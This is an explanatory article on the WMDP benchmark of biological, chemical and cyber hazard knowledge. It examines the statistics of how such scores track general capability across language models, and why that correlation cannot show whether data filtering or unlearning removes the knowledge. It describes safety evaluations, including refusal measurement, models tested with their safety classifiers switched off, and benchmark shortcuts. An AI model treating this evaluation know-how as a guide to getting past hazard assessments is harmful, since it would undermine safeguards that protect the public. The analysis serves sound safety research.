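# Hazard knowledge and general capability in AI models: what a correlation across models shows, and what changing one model shows

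## What does a test of hazard knowledge measure?

Hazard knowledge is knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or mount a cyberattack. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, differ in how much of it they hold. Across many models, scores on tests of hazard knowledge are strongly correlated with general capability. But developers have lowered individual models' scores on these tests while preserving most of their other abilities.

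General capability here means a single number summarising a model's results on many ordinary benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models in subjects such as mathematics, law and reading comprehension. There are also tests of hazard knowledge, and how much the two findings conflict depends partly on what those tests measure.

### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the research uses one public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) with 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

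Every question has four options. In the usual set-up, these are labelled A to D and the tester records the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model cannot leave a blank, so random guessing earns about 25%. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 50% therefore means it can answer only a third of the questions without guessing. GPT-4, the strongest model in the 2024 paper, scored 82.2% in biology, 64.7% in chemistry and 55.3% in cybersecurity. On that simple assumption, it could answer about 76%, 53% and 40% of the questions without guessing.

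The three parts differ in size and in kind. Cybersecurity supplies 54% of the questions, so it has the most weight in a pooled score. Chemistry has only 408 questions, so a score near 50% has a sampling margin of about five percentage points either way, compared with less than three in biology. The biology questions mostly test facts from published research, whereas many of the cybersecurity questions require the model to read program code or recorded network traffic and work out what it does, which is closer to testing a skill.

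A public test of hazardous knowledge could spread that knowledge, so Li and colleagues asked about material that borders on it without containing it. They took their questions from between general science, which a model should keep, and sensitive information. A question may cover a precursor of the hazardous knowledge (something a person would have to learn first), a neighbour (a nearby topic in the same field) or a component (one of several parts that an attack would need). Experts flagged questions that seemed too sensitive, and Li and colleagues dropped them. Two further experts then screened every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped to check the set against US export controls.

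### Knowledge, skill, willingness and harm

WMDP directly tests only what a model knows. It does not directly test whether the model can use that knowledge over a long task, whether it will answer, or whether anyone comes to harm. Li and colleagues take a low score to suggest that a model lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse, but they do not take a high score to show that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the long series of steps needed to make a weapon.

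A low score suggests that a model also lacks more sensitive knowledge, because a model that doesn't know the precursors is unlikely to know what builds on them. This inference is most reliable for a model that nobody has altered with the test in mind. Researchers who try to lower a score tend to work from the same literature as the people who wrote the questions. For biology, Li and colleagues' own removal corpus included the papers behind the WMDP questions. The score could therefore fall more than the model's more sensitive knowledge does. Li and colleagues checked for this with a private set of more hazardous biology questions, found that performance fell there too, and concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy. The questions are also fixed, while biological and cyber threats change, so a low score on the 2024 set is weaker evidence each year about newer dangers.

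Skill is different from recall. Li and colleagues concede that a model that has memorised a fact may do as well on a given question as one that understands it. They suspect that this happens often in biology, since many of the questions came from open-access papers that the models had probably seen in training. Newer tests measure skill more directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent must interpret raw experimental data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another test, in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, with benign organisms as stand-ins.

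Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measure knowledge and compliance separately. They measure knowledge by accuracy on WMDP, whose questions are generally benign and rarely refused. The toolkit compares the probabilities a model assigns to the four answer letters, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused. They measure compliance by how often a model complies with a separate set of openly harmful requests. They then multiply the two rates to estimate the model's effective dangerous capabilities. The estimate is rough because blind guessing scores 25% on WMDP, so a model that had no hazard knowledge but complied with every request would still score about 0.25.

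Willingness can also change a lot while knowledge stays the same. In Pan and Wang's *ICCU* (2026), a language model writes refusal rules in plain English, and the system applies them to each incoming question without changing the model's parameters (the numbers, adjusted in training, that store what it has learned). Two models under these rules declined more than 93% of the WMDP questions in each subject, but fewer than 4% of the questions in MMLU, an exam covering 57 ordinary subjects. Switching the rules off would restore the original model. Pan and Wang call their method unlearning, but it lowers the model's willingness to answer and leaves its knowledge unchanged.

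Actual harm is the outcome furthest removed from what a test of hazard knowledge measures. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model a virology workflow. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations, so refusals were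 less of an obstacle than in ordinary use.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the workflow. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A pooled analysis estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

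This test used mid-2025 models, so it is now dated. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They also found frequent bad advice, and more accurate advice from 2026 models. Part of the gap between exam results and laboratory results therefore came from the models' mistakes on problems that the exams had not posed, and that part is shrinking. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) add that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, which makes inexperience a poor safeguard.

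Even a trial like this one measures only help with laboratory work. Harm also requires someone who intends it, can get materials and equipment, and isn't stopped. Li and colleagues discuss the objection that materials and equipment are the real bottleneck, and reply that automation and outsourcing may ease it. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, summarises a preprint that is mainly about the gap between biosecurity evaluations and an estimate of real-world risk.

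### Scoring without the knowledge

A model can also beat chance on a multiple-choice exam without knowing the subject, because the options can hint at the answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the test, which is 21 points above chance.

They then showed three language models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 probably didn't get its score by remembering the published test, since its reported training data end in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.81%. If they had guessed at random and independently, all three would have been right on about 20.

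O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, which left a stricter subset of 868. They also made a version without answer options. In this version, the model receives only the question. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately, corrects for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The options never appear together, so the model cannot compare them. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with an option like "Both A and C". Removing 197 such questions from the original set left 1,076.

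The effect on scores appears in three versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text and the other two with data filtering, which means leaving out texts on a chosen subject, in this case hazard-related biology.

| Version of the model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The 868 remaining questions |
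|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weaker filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Stronger filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

The unfiltered model scores 28 points above chance on the full test, but only 18 points above chance on the stricter subset. A good part of its apparent knowledge came from items that other models can answer without seeing the question.

However, the unfiltered model was probably using real knowledge on many of the 405 questions, because filtering out biology texts cut the score on them by 17 to 24 points. A trick like picking the longest option needs no biology, so it should have worked equally well after filtering. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of twelve other multiple-choice benchmarks, offers similar evidence. On three of them, models scored well from the options alone, but often by working out what the question must have been, which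 usually requires some knowledge of the subject. The full WMDP-Bio score therefore overstates a model's knowledge, while the stricter subset probably understates it, because it leaves out some fair but easy questions along with the faulty ones.

Familiarity with exams could also distort the comparison between filtered and unfiltered models if the filter happened to remove exam-like text. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the one with the weaker filter extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, which they had screened to remove hazard-related biology. Both models gained about two points on the stricter subset, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points.

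Shortcuts can also add to the correlation between hazard scores and general capability across unrelated models. The ability to work out an answer from the options helps on almost any multiple-choice exam, including those that feed into a general capability score. If stronger models are better at this, part of the correlation reflects shared exam technique rather than knowledge of weapons or hacking. Results from three models are too few to estimate how large that part is.

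### Three kinds of comparison

Researchers compare hazard scores between model families, between sizes within a family, and between versions of one model. A family is a set of models that one developer has built to broadly the same design. Li and colleagues compare GPT-4 with Yi-34B and Mixtral, which differ in nearly everything, including developer, training data, size and later fine-tuning. The correlation between hazard scores and general capability comes largely from collections of models that differ this much. It helps researchers estimate the hazard score of a new model trained in the usual way.

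Models in the same family have much more in common than models from different families. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. A rise in hazard score from the smallest model in a family to the largest is better evidence of the effect of size than a comparison between families. But a larger model generally learns more about everything, and nobody has tried to limit what the models in such a series learn about one subject while their knowledge of the others grows.

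To learn whether hazard knowledge can change separately from general capability, researchers have to change one model or its training and keep everything else the same. This is a within-model intervention, and testing the model with and without the change gives a matched comparison. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of the same design on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) each, but varied which texts the filter let through. Li and colleagues instead took finished models and tested each before and after unlearning, which is further training meant to lower performance on a chosen subject. Such results hold for the model, size and method that the researchers tried, and applying them to a model a hundred times larger requires separate evidence.

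## How closely does hazard knowledge follow general capability across models?

Models that do well on ordinary benchmarks usually do well on WMDP too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how consistently this holds across 26 chat models from eight developers. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which a developer can do with any safety benchmark on which more capable models automatically score better. Ren and colleagues therefore calculated how closely scores on dozens of safety benchmarks follow general capability.

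### Turning twelve benchmarks into one score

The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve ordinary benchmarks. These include school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), the 57-subject exam MMLU, medical exam questions (MedQA), and tests of logic, reading and common sense. None of them tests hazard knowledge, although MMLU has sections on the related subjects of virology and computer security.

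Scores may vary widely across models on one benchmark and only slightly on another. To make the benchmarks comparable, Ren and colleagues standardised the scores on each one by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A model that scores one standard deviation above the mean on any benchmark therefore gets +1 on it.

The next step is principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. That sum is the first principal component. If *z*<sub>ij</sub> is the standardised score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and *w*<sub>j</sub> is the weight of that benchmark, the capability score of model *i* is

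*c*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>i1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>i2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>12</sub>*z*<sub>i12</sub>

where the squares of the weights add up to one. Among the chat models, this single number accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the twelve benchmarks. In a separate run on 27 base models, which have had no chat training, it accounts for 78.3%. The remaining 29% or so among chat models consists of particular strengths and weaknesses that a single number cannot hold.

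The scores have no natural unit, and zero is the average of the set. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, just ahead of Llama-3 70B at 4.58. Llama-2 7B scored −1.86, and the smallest model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, came last with −7.56.

Finally, Ren and colleagues compared the capability scores with the scores on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. This involves ranking the models twice, once by each score, and taking the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. With *n* models and no ties, the correlation is

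ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A rank correlation equals 1 if ranking the models by hazard knowledge and by general capability gives the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Because it uses only the order, a high value doesn't show how many points the hazard score rises as capability grows.

### What Ren and colleagues found

The published correlations between WMDP scores and general capability are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number means a safer model. For WMDP, they reversed the accuracy, so a model that knows more gets a lower score. They also write correlations as percentages, so their figure of −87.5% for biology means that the rank correlation between capability and correct answers is +0.875.

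| Part of WMDP | Capability score, 26 chat models | Capability score, 27 base models | Training compute, 21 chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% | −92.5% | −91.1% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | −90.8% | −83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | −88.4% | −85.7% |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ren and colleagues could find it in public records, or estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, for 21 of the 26 chat models. Compute doesn't depend on any benchmark, so the last column shows that the pattern isn't just a result of which twelve benchmarks were chosen for the capability score. Exam technique could still contribute to the pattern, because it may also improve with compute.

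With 26 models, a correlation of 0.875 means that a model's ranks on hazard knowledge and general capability typically differ by just under four places (the root mean square of *d*). If the two rankings were unrelated, the typical difference would be between ten and eleven places.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure similar things. Among their chat models, pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5%. MMLU and MedQA, which are both part of the capability score, have correlations with it of 83.2% and 89.7%. WMDP's biology section, which isn't part of the score, follows general capability about as closely as an ordinary exam does.

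Strong models have more hazard knowledge than weak ones, but capability is a poor guide to how a model will behave when someone asks for that knowledge. When Ren and colleagues put plainly harmful biological and chemical requests to the same kind of chat models, the rate at which models resisted had a correlation of only −9.3% with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models choose dangerous tools while carrying out tasks, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safe behaviour and the models' ratings from human users.

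The cybersecurity result may also depend on the test. Ren and colleagues included the exploitation tasks from CyberSecEval 2, another set of cybersecurity evaluations, and found that the magnitude of the correlation with capability was only about 0.50 among chat models and 0.38 among base models. So the 86.0% figure for WMDP's questions may not carry over to every measure of hacking ability.

Ren and colleagues concluded that models' potential for weaponisation increases significantly as they become more capable, and that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing. A developer can raise the score on a benchmark such as MMLU by training a larger model, but this would normally worsen the score on the reversed WMDP scale. To improve that score without giving up general capability, the developer would have to suppress the hazard knowledge specifically.

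That conclusion holds for a developer who is making models stronger. It holds less well when someone compares unrelated models, since a very weak model looks safe on WMDP simply because it knows little about anything. Ren and colleagues also only compared existing models, so their correlation cannot show whether a developer could remove hazard knowledge from one of them.

### How precise is the estimate?

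With only 26 models, the correlation has a wide margin of error. A standard approximation (Fisher's transformation) converts a correlation *r* into ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models. For a correlation of 0.875 across 26 independent models, this gives a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.62 to 0.91 for chemistry and 0.71 to 0.94 for cybersecurity. These intervals overlap so much that the differences between the three subjects may be due to chance, as may biology's slightly higher correlation with compute.

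The true uncertainty is larger because the models aren't independent. Five of the 26 are Llama models and eight belong to the Qwen1.5 family, so the eighth Qwen model adds less evidence than a first model from a new developer would. Qwen1.5 also strongly influences the lower end of the ranking, making up four of the six weakest models. Within the family, capability increases with size, except that the 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions are out of order.

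If the 26 models carried only as much information as eight independent ones, one for each developer, the interval would run from 0.44 to 0.98. This assumption is extreme, since models of very different sizes add information even within a family, so the right interval lies somewhere between this one and the earlier one. Hazard knowledge and capability are clearly related under any of these assumptions, but the data don't show whether the relationship is moderately strong or nearly perfect.

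A good check is to repeat the calculation while leaving out one developer at a time. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, illustrates why leaving out single models isn't enough. The audit looked for a common pattern in the scores of 18 models. The pattern's direction held in 17 of 18 trials that left out one model, but in only seven of eight that left out all of one developer's models. Without Meta's models, one benchmark moved to the opposite side of the pattern.

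Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Even if the biology correlation of 0.875 were exact, the two measures would share about 77% of the variance in ranks, leaving 23% unshared. The unshared part is about 34% for chemistry and 26% for cybersecurity. Some of it is measurement error, particularly in chemistry with its 408 questions. Some may come from differences in training data that make one model better at biology than its general ability would suggest, and some from strengths and weaknesses that the capability score doesn't measure. The correlation alone cannot separate these sources.

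### How the choice of models changes a correlation

A correlation depends on which models are included. Ren and colleagues used a very broad set, from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, and breadth tends to raise a correlation. Small departures from the trend change the ranking a lot when models have similar ability, but hardly affect it when ability varies widely.

By a standard formula for linear correlations, a correlation of 0.875 would fall to about 0.67 if the spread in capability were half as large and the scatter around the trend stayed the same. This matters when comparing the leading models of a given year, which differ much less in general ability than Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Mixtral 8x22B do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found, in an experiment built on WMDP's chemistry questions, that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70% to 75%, Claude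 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%, although all four came from leading developers.

The choice of models can even reverse the sign of a correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) used a public leaderboard of models with downloadable weights to compare scores on MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, with scores on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Across all 4,576 models the correlation was about +0.50, so models that did better on one usually did better on the other. But in a subset of 188 models with more detailed public results, the correlation was −0.64, with an interval from −0.71 to −0.54.

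Sampling error cannot explain such a gap. The subset contained too many well-known models and had a different mix of sizes. Sha and Zhao attribute much of the reversal to size, but after they controlled for the number of parameters, the correlation was still −0.63 in the subset and +0.32 in the full set. They suspect that the way people selected or trained the models in the subset also contributed. For instance, a developer who concentrates on mathematics may produce a model that is strong on MATH and unremarkable on MuSR.

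Other correlations on the same leaderboard are much more stable. The correlation between BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is 0.96, and it stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subsets that Sha and Zhao tried. WMDP's correlations with general capability may be closer to these stable ones, since they are as strong among Ren and colleagues' base models as among their chat models. However, this is a weak check, because the base and chat models come largely from the same families.

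Very small sets of models can also mislead by showing a correlation that disappears in a larger set. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety benchmarks, R-Judge and AgentHarm, in seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. In 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

A high overall correlation can also come partly from a gap between two groups. In *OMNIVCBENCH*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models about figures from cell biology papers and scored them both by multiple choice and by having another model grade their written answers. Across eleven models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.938. The correlation was 0.955 among the seven open-weight models but only 0.208 among the four proprietary ones, which scored much higher than the rest on both measures.

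With only four proprietary models, the correlation of 0.208 has an approximate interval from −0.94 to 0.97, which is too wide to show whether the two measures are related in that group. The split does show that a pooled figure may be a poor guide to the strongest group. The experiment compared two answer formats and did not test hazard knowledge, but the same caution applies to WMDP because all 26 of Ren and colleagues' chat models had downloadable weights. They left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons, and when they calculated a capability score for GPT-4o separately, it was well above all the others.

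There is some direct evidence that benchmark scores are less closely correlated among the strongest models. Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 models by overall performance and estimated how many independent dimensions the six benchmarks measure at each level. A value of 1 would mean that every benchmark ranks the models the same way. The estimate fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. Sha and Zhao think the developers of the strongest models take more varied approaches, some concentrating on reasoning and others on knowledge or following instructions. If hazard scores follow the same pattern, general capability predicts them less well for leading models than the figure of 0.875 suggests.

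### Larger models in the same family

Comparing models of different sizes within one family shows how many points the hazard score rises with size, which a rank correlation does not show. Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy on all three parts of WMDP for two model families.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 57% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 66% | 46% | 40% |
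| Llama-3.1 8B | 73% | 53% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 83% | 67% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 85% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 67% | 44% | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75% | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 81% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 84% | 64% | 63% |

Accuracy rises at every step in both families and all three subjects. These models' training is close to default training, which uses the usual broad data and has no step aimed at hazard knowledge. Their refusal training has little effect on WMDP accuracy. General ability also rises. On 100 harmless trivia questions, graded answer quality went from 80% to 97% in the Llama series and from 69% to 97% in the Qwen series.

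In the Llama series, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters adds 16 points in biology, but going from 70 billion to 405 billion adds only two. Chemistry and cybersecurity each gain six points over that last step. Biology scores are flattening partly because larger models have fewer questions left to improve on. Under the simple guessing assumption, the largest Llama model can already answer about 80% of them without guessing. Scores at the bottom of the biology scale are also less informative than they look, since the smallest Qwen model's 51% is only five points better than always choosing the longest option.

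Under default training, hazard knowledge depends on more than model size. The largest Qwen model scores 63% in cybersecurity, seven points more than the Llama model of nearly the same size and about the same as the Llama model more than five times its size. In chemistry, the similarly sized Llama model is three points ahead. General capability alone does not easily explain such differences between subjects, which probably reflect each developer's training data and methods.

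The two series therefore confirm the direction of the trend without the mixture of developers in Ren and colleagues' set. But they include only ten models from two developers, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that establishing a general pattern would require testing other families.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in Ren and colleagues' study are now far behind the leading ones, so one number may no longer describe general capability as well as it did. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks as of May 2026. Only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. In blocks of models and benchmarks with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation. When they hid a known score, a method based on two factors predicted it from the others with a typical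 error of 4.6 points.

Ordinary abilities thus still largely rise and fall together, although two factors now describe them better than one. Anyone repeating Ren and colleagues' calculation should therefore test both factors. If hazard scores depend partly on the second, a model's position on the first will predict them less accurately, and other benchmarks will predict some of the variance in hazard scores that isn't shared with the first.

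Knowledge of different subjects is especially closely linked. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, which include biology, chemistry and economics, have an average correlation of 0.95 with one another across models. A model that knows more economics than other models nearly always knows more biology too. A strong correlation between WMDP biology and general capability is therefore to be expected in models trained on broad data, and it isn't evidence of a special link between capability and weapons knowledge.

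Estimates based only on recent leading models will tend to be imprecise because there are few such models. *FUSE* (2026) tested twelve newer models on biology and chemistry knowledge and on their defences against misuse. The rank correlation between knowledge and defence was 0.557, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.88. With twelve models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant. If a study of twelve models found the same correlation between hazard knowledge and capability as Ren and colleagues, 0.875, the approximate interval would still run from 0.60 to 0.96.

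WMDP is also becoming less useful for such comparisons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported widespread saturation on tests of hazardous chemical knowledge, across model families and sizes. It gives a human expert baseline of 43.3% on WMDP's chemistry section, which the 3-billion-parameter Llama model slightly exceeds in Dombrowski and colleagues' results. When most models score near the top of a test, their order depends on differences of a point or two, many of which are noise. The rank correlation with capability can then fall even if stronger models still know more. A lower correlation among newer models would therefore be ambiguous unless it came from a test with enough difficult questions to separate them.

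## Why does this not show what can be changed in one model?

Quite different causes would produce the same correlation between hazard scores and general capability. A developer might be able to lower one model's hazard knowledge without changing its other abilities, but that depends on which cause explains the correlation.

### A simple causal model

Suppose that a model's hazard score has two main sources. Some correct answers come from general ability, since a capable model can reason from ordinary biology or rule out poor options on a topic it has never read about. Others come from having read texts that contain the hazardous material. In symbols,

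*H* = *aG* + *bD* + *e*

where *H* is the hazard score in percentage points above chance, *G* is general capability, *D* is exposure to hazardous texts during training, and *e* is everything else, including measurement error. The coefficient *a* is the number of points that one more unit of capability adds if exposure stays the same. The coefficient *b* is the number of points that one more unit of exposure adds if capability stays the same.

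Under default training, *D* rises with *G*. Developers make models stronger largely by spending more computation on them, and some of that computation goes into reading more of the same web. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that large-scale pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text, gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately". A developer who adds web text to improve a model's general science will also add some papers on pathogens and toxins. This relation can be written as *D* = *cG* + *u*, where *u* stands for differences in exposure that have nothing to do with capability. Substituting it into the first equation gives

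*H* = (*a* + *bc*)*G* + *bu* + *e*

A comparison across models can estimate the combined slope, *a* + *bc*, but not *a* and *b* separately. If *G*, *u* and *e* vary independently, with standard deviations σ<sub>G</sub>, σ<sub>u</sub> and σ<sub>e</sub>, the linear correlation between hazard score and capability is

*r* = (*a* + *bc*)σ<sub>G</sub> / √((*a* + *bc*)²σ<sub>G</sub>² + *b*²σ<sub>u</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²)

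When *u* and *e* vary little, the denominator is barely larger than the numerator, so *r* is close to 1. This is true whether all hazard knowledge comes from general ability (*b* = 0) or all of it comes from the texts (*a* = 0).

The two possibilities lead to very different results when someone intervenes. If a developer removes an amount *d* of exposure and leaves capability unchanged, the hazard score falls by *b* × *d*. The table shows the results for a made-up model with *G* = 8, assuming *c* = 1 (so *D* is also 8) and no noise.

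| | Texts matter most | General ability matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Points per unit of capability (*a*) | 1 | 4 |
| Points per unit of exposure (*b*) | 4 | 1 |
| Score after default training | 65% | 65% |
| Score with all hazardous text left out | 33% | 57% |

In both columns, the default-trained models' scores rise by five points per unit of capability, so the correlation is exactly 1. But leaving out the texts lowers the model's score close to the 25% expected from guessing in one column, and by only eight points in the other.

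A researcher could in principle separate *a* from *b* by measuring each model's exposure and including it in a regression. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' documentation often omits even the amount of data they filtered out. Better records would only partly help, because the regression needs models whose exposure is unusual for their capability. If *D* and *G* had a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of *b* would be about 3.2 times as large as if they were uncorrelated. At 0.99 it would be about seven times as large, and with 26 models the estimate would be nearly useless.

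Other research on benchmark scores has the same limitation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) extracts underlying capabilities from a public leaderboard. It describes the resulting model as "purely observational" and recommends interventions as the next step.

An experiment on a different kind of knowledge shows how to measure *b* directly. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 sets of new programming tasks. Each task offers four values, and the right one depends on a private fact that a model cannot work out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task had a score with exposure to its fact and a score without it.

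Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Exposure added between 3.22 and 10.66 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The larger model, Gemma 4 31B, gained more than Mistral 7B on database queries but less on Python tasks. In this experiment *a* is close to zero by design, because general ability can't reveal a private fact. WMDP is different because a capable model can work out some of the answers. Singh also added facts to finished models, which may not have the same effect as leaving texts out from the start.

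### Where the simple model is too simple

The equation adds the contributions of capability and exposure. They may instead multiply, because a larger model usually learns more from the same text. In the extreme case, *H* = *kGD*. If a developer trains every size of model in a family on identical data, exposure is the same for all of them, and the hazard score rises in exact proportion to capability. But if the developer left out the hazardous texts, *D* would be zero and even the largest model would score at chance. The rising scores in the Llama and Qwen series therefore don't show that capability alone produces hazard knowledge either.

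Exposure may also have diminishing returns. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from English training documents with occasional French phrases. If a little text on a subject teaches a model a lot, removing half of the hazardous texts could have almost no effect, while removing nearly all of them could have a large one. A single value of *b* would then be misleading.

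An intervention can also damage general capability. If it lowers *G* by *g*, the hazard score falls by *b* × *d* + *a* × *g*, and the *a* × *g* part of this apparent success comes from making the model worse overall. Researchers therefore have to test the retained domain (everything the intervention is supposed to leave intact) as well as the target domain.

Finally, *D* describes data filtering better than unlearning, because unlearning starts after a model has been trained on the texts. The equation covers unlearning only if *D* means the exposure whose effects remain in the model. Those effects may be hard to remove even if filtering would have prevented them.

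### How little one exception changes the correlation

A rank correlation can stay high even when one model departs sharply from the trend. Suppose 26 models, the same number as Ren and colleagues' chat models, rank in the same order on general capability and hazard knowledge. The correlation is then 1.

Now suppose that a developer removes most of the hazard knowledge from the model ranked 20th in capability, so that it falls to 5th in hazard knowledge. Its ranks differ by 15, which contributes 225 to the sum of squared differences. The 15 models that it drops past each move up one place and contribute 1 each. The sum is 240, and the formula for Spearman's correlation gives

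ρ = 1 − (6 × 240)/(26 × 675) = 0.918

The correlation has fallen only from 1.00 to 0.92. Counting from the bottom of Ren and colleagues' list, the 20th model is Qwen-1.5 with 110 billion parameters and the 5th is Qwen-1.5 with 4 billion. A developer could therefore give a large model about as much hazard knowledge as one with less than a twentieth of its parameters, and the correlation across models would still look very strong.

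By the same arithmetic, a model that drops *k* places adds *k*² + *k* to the sum. Even if the most capable of the 26 models fell to last place in hazard knowledge, the sum would be 650 and the correlation 0.78. That is still higher than the average correlation of 0.675 that Ren and colleagues found between pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks.

The reported correlation of 0.875 for biology corresponds to a sum of squared rank differences of about 366. One model dropping 15 places would account for only 240 of that. There is no indication that any of the 26 models had hazard knowledge removed, but the correlation alone could not rule it out.

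A change that affected every model might not alter the correlation. If all the developers filtered their data and every hazard score fell by half, the models would stay in the same order and the rank correlation would still be 1. To detect the change, a researcher would have to look at the scores or, better, compare each model with a version trained on unfiltered data.

### The ecological fallacy

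Sociologists have studied a related problem. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) examined the common practice of using statistics about places to draw conclusions about people. Robinson called correlations between the properties of groups "ecological" and compared them with correlations between individuals in the 1930 United States census. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that the two must agree.

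| Correlation with illiteracy | Nine census divisions | 48 states | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being born abroad | −0.619 | −0.526 | +0.118 |

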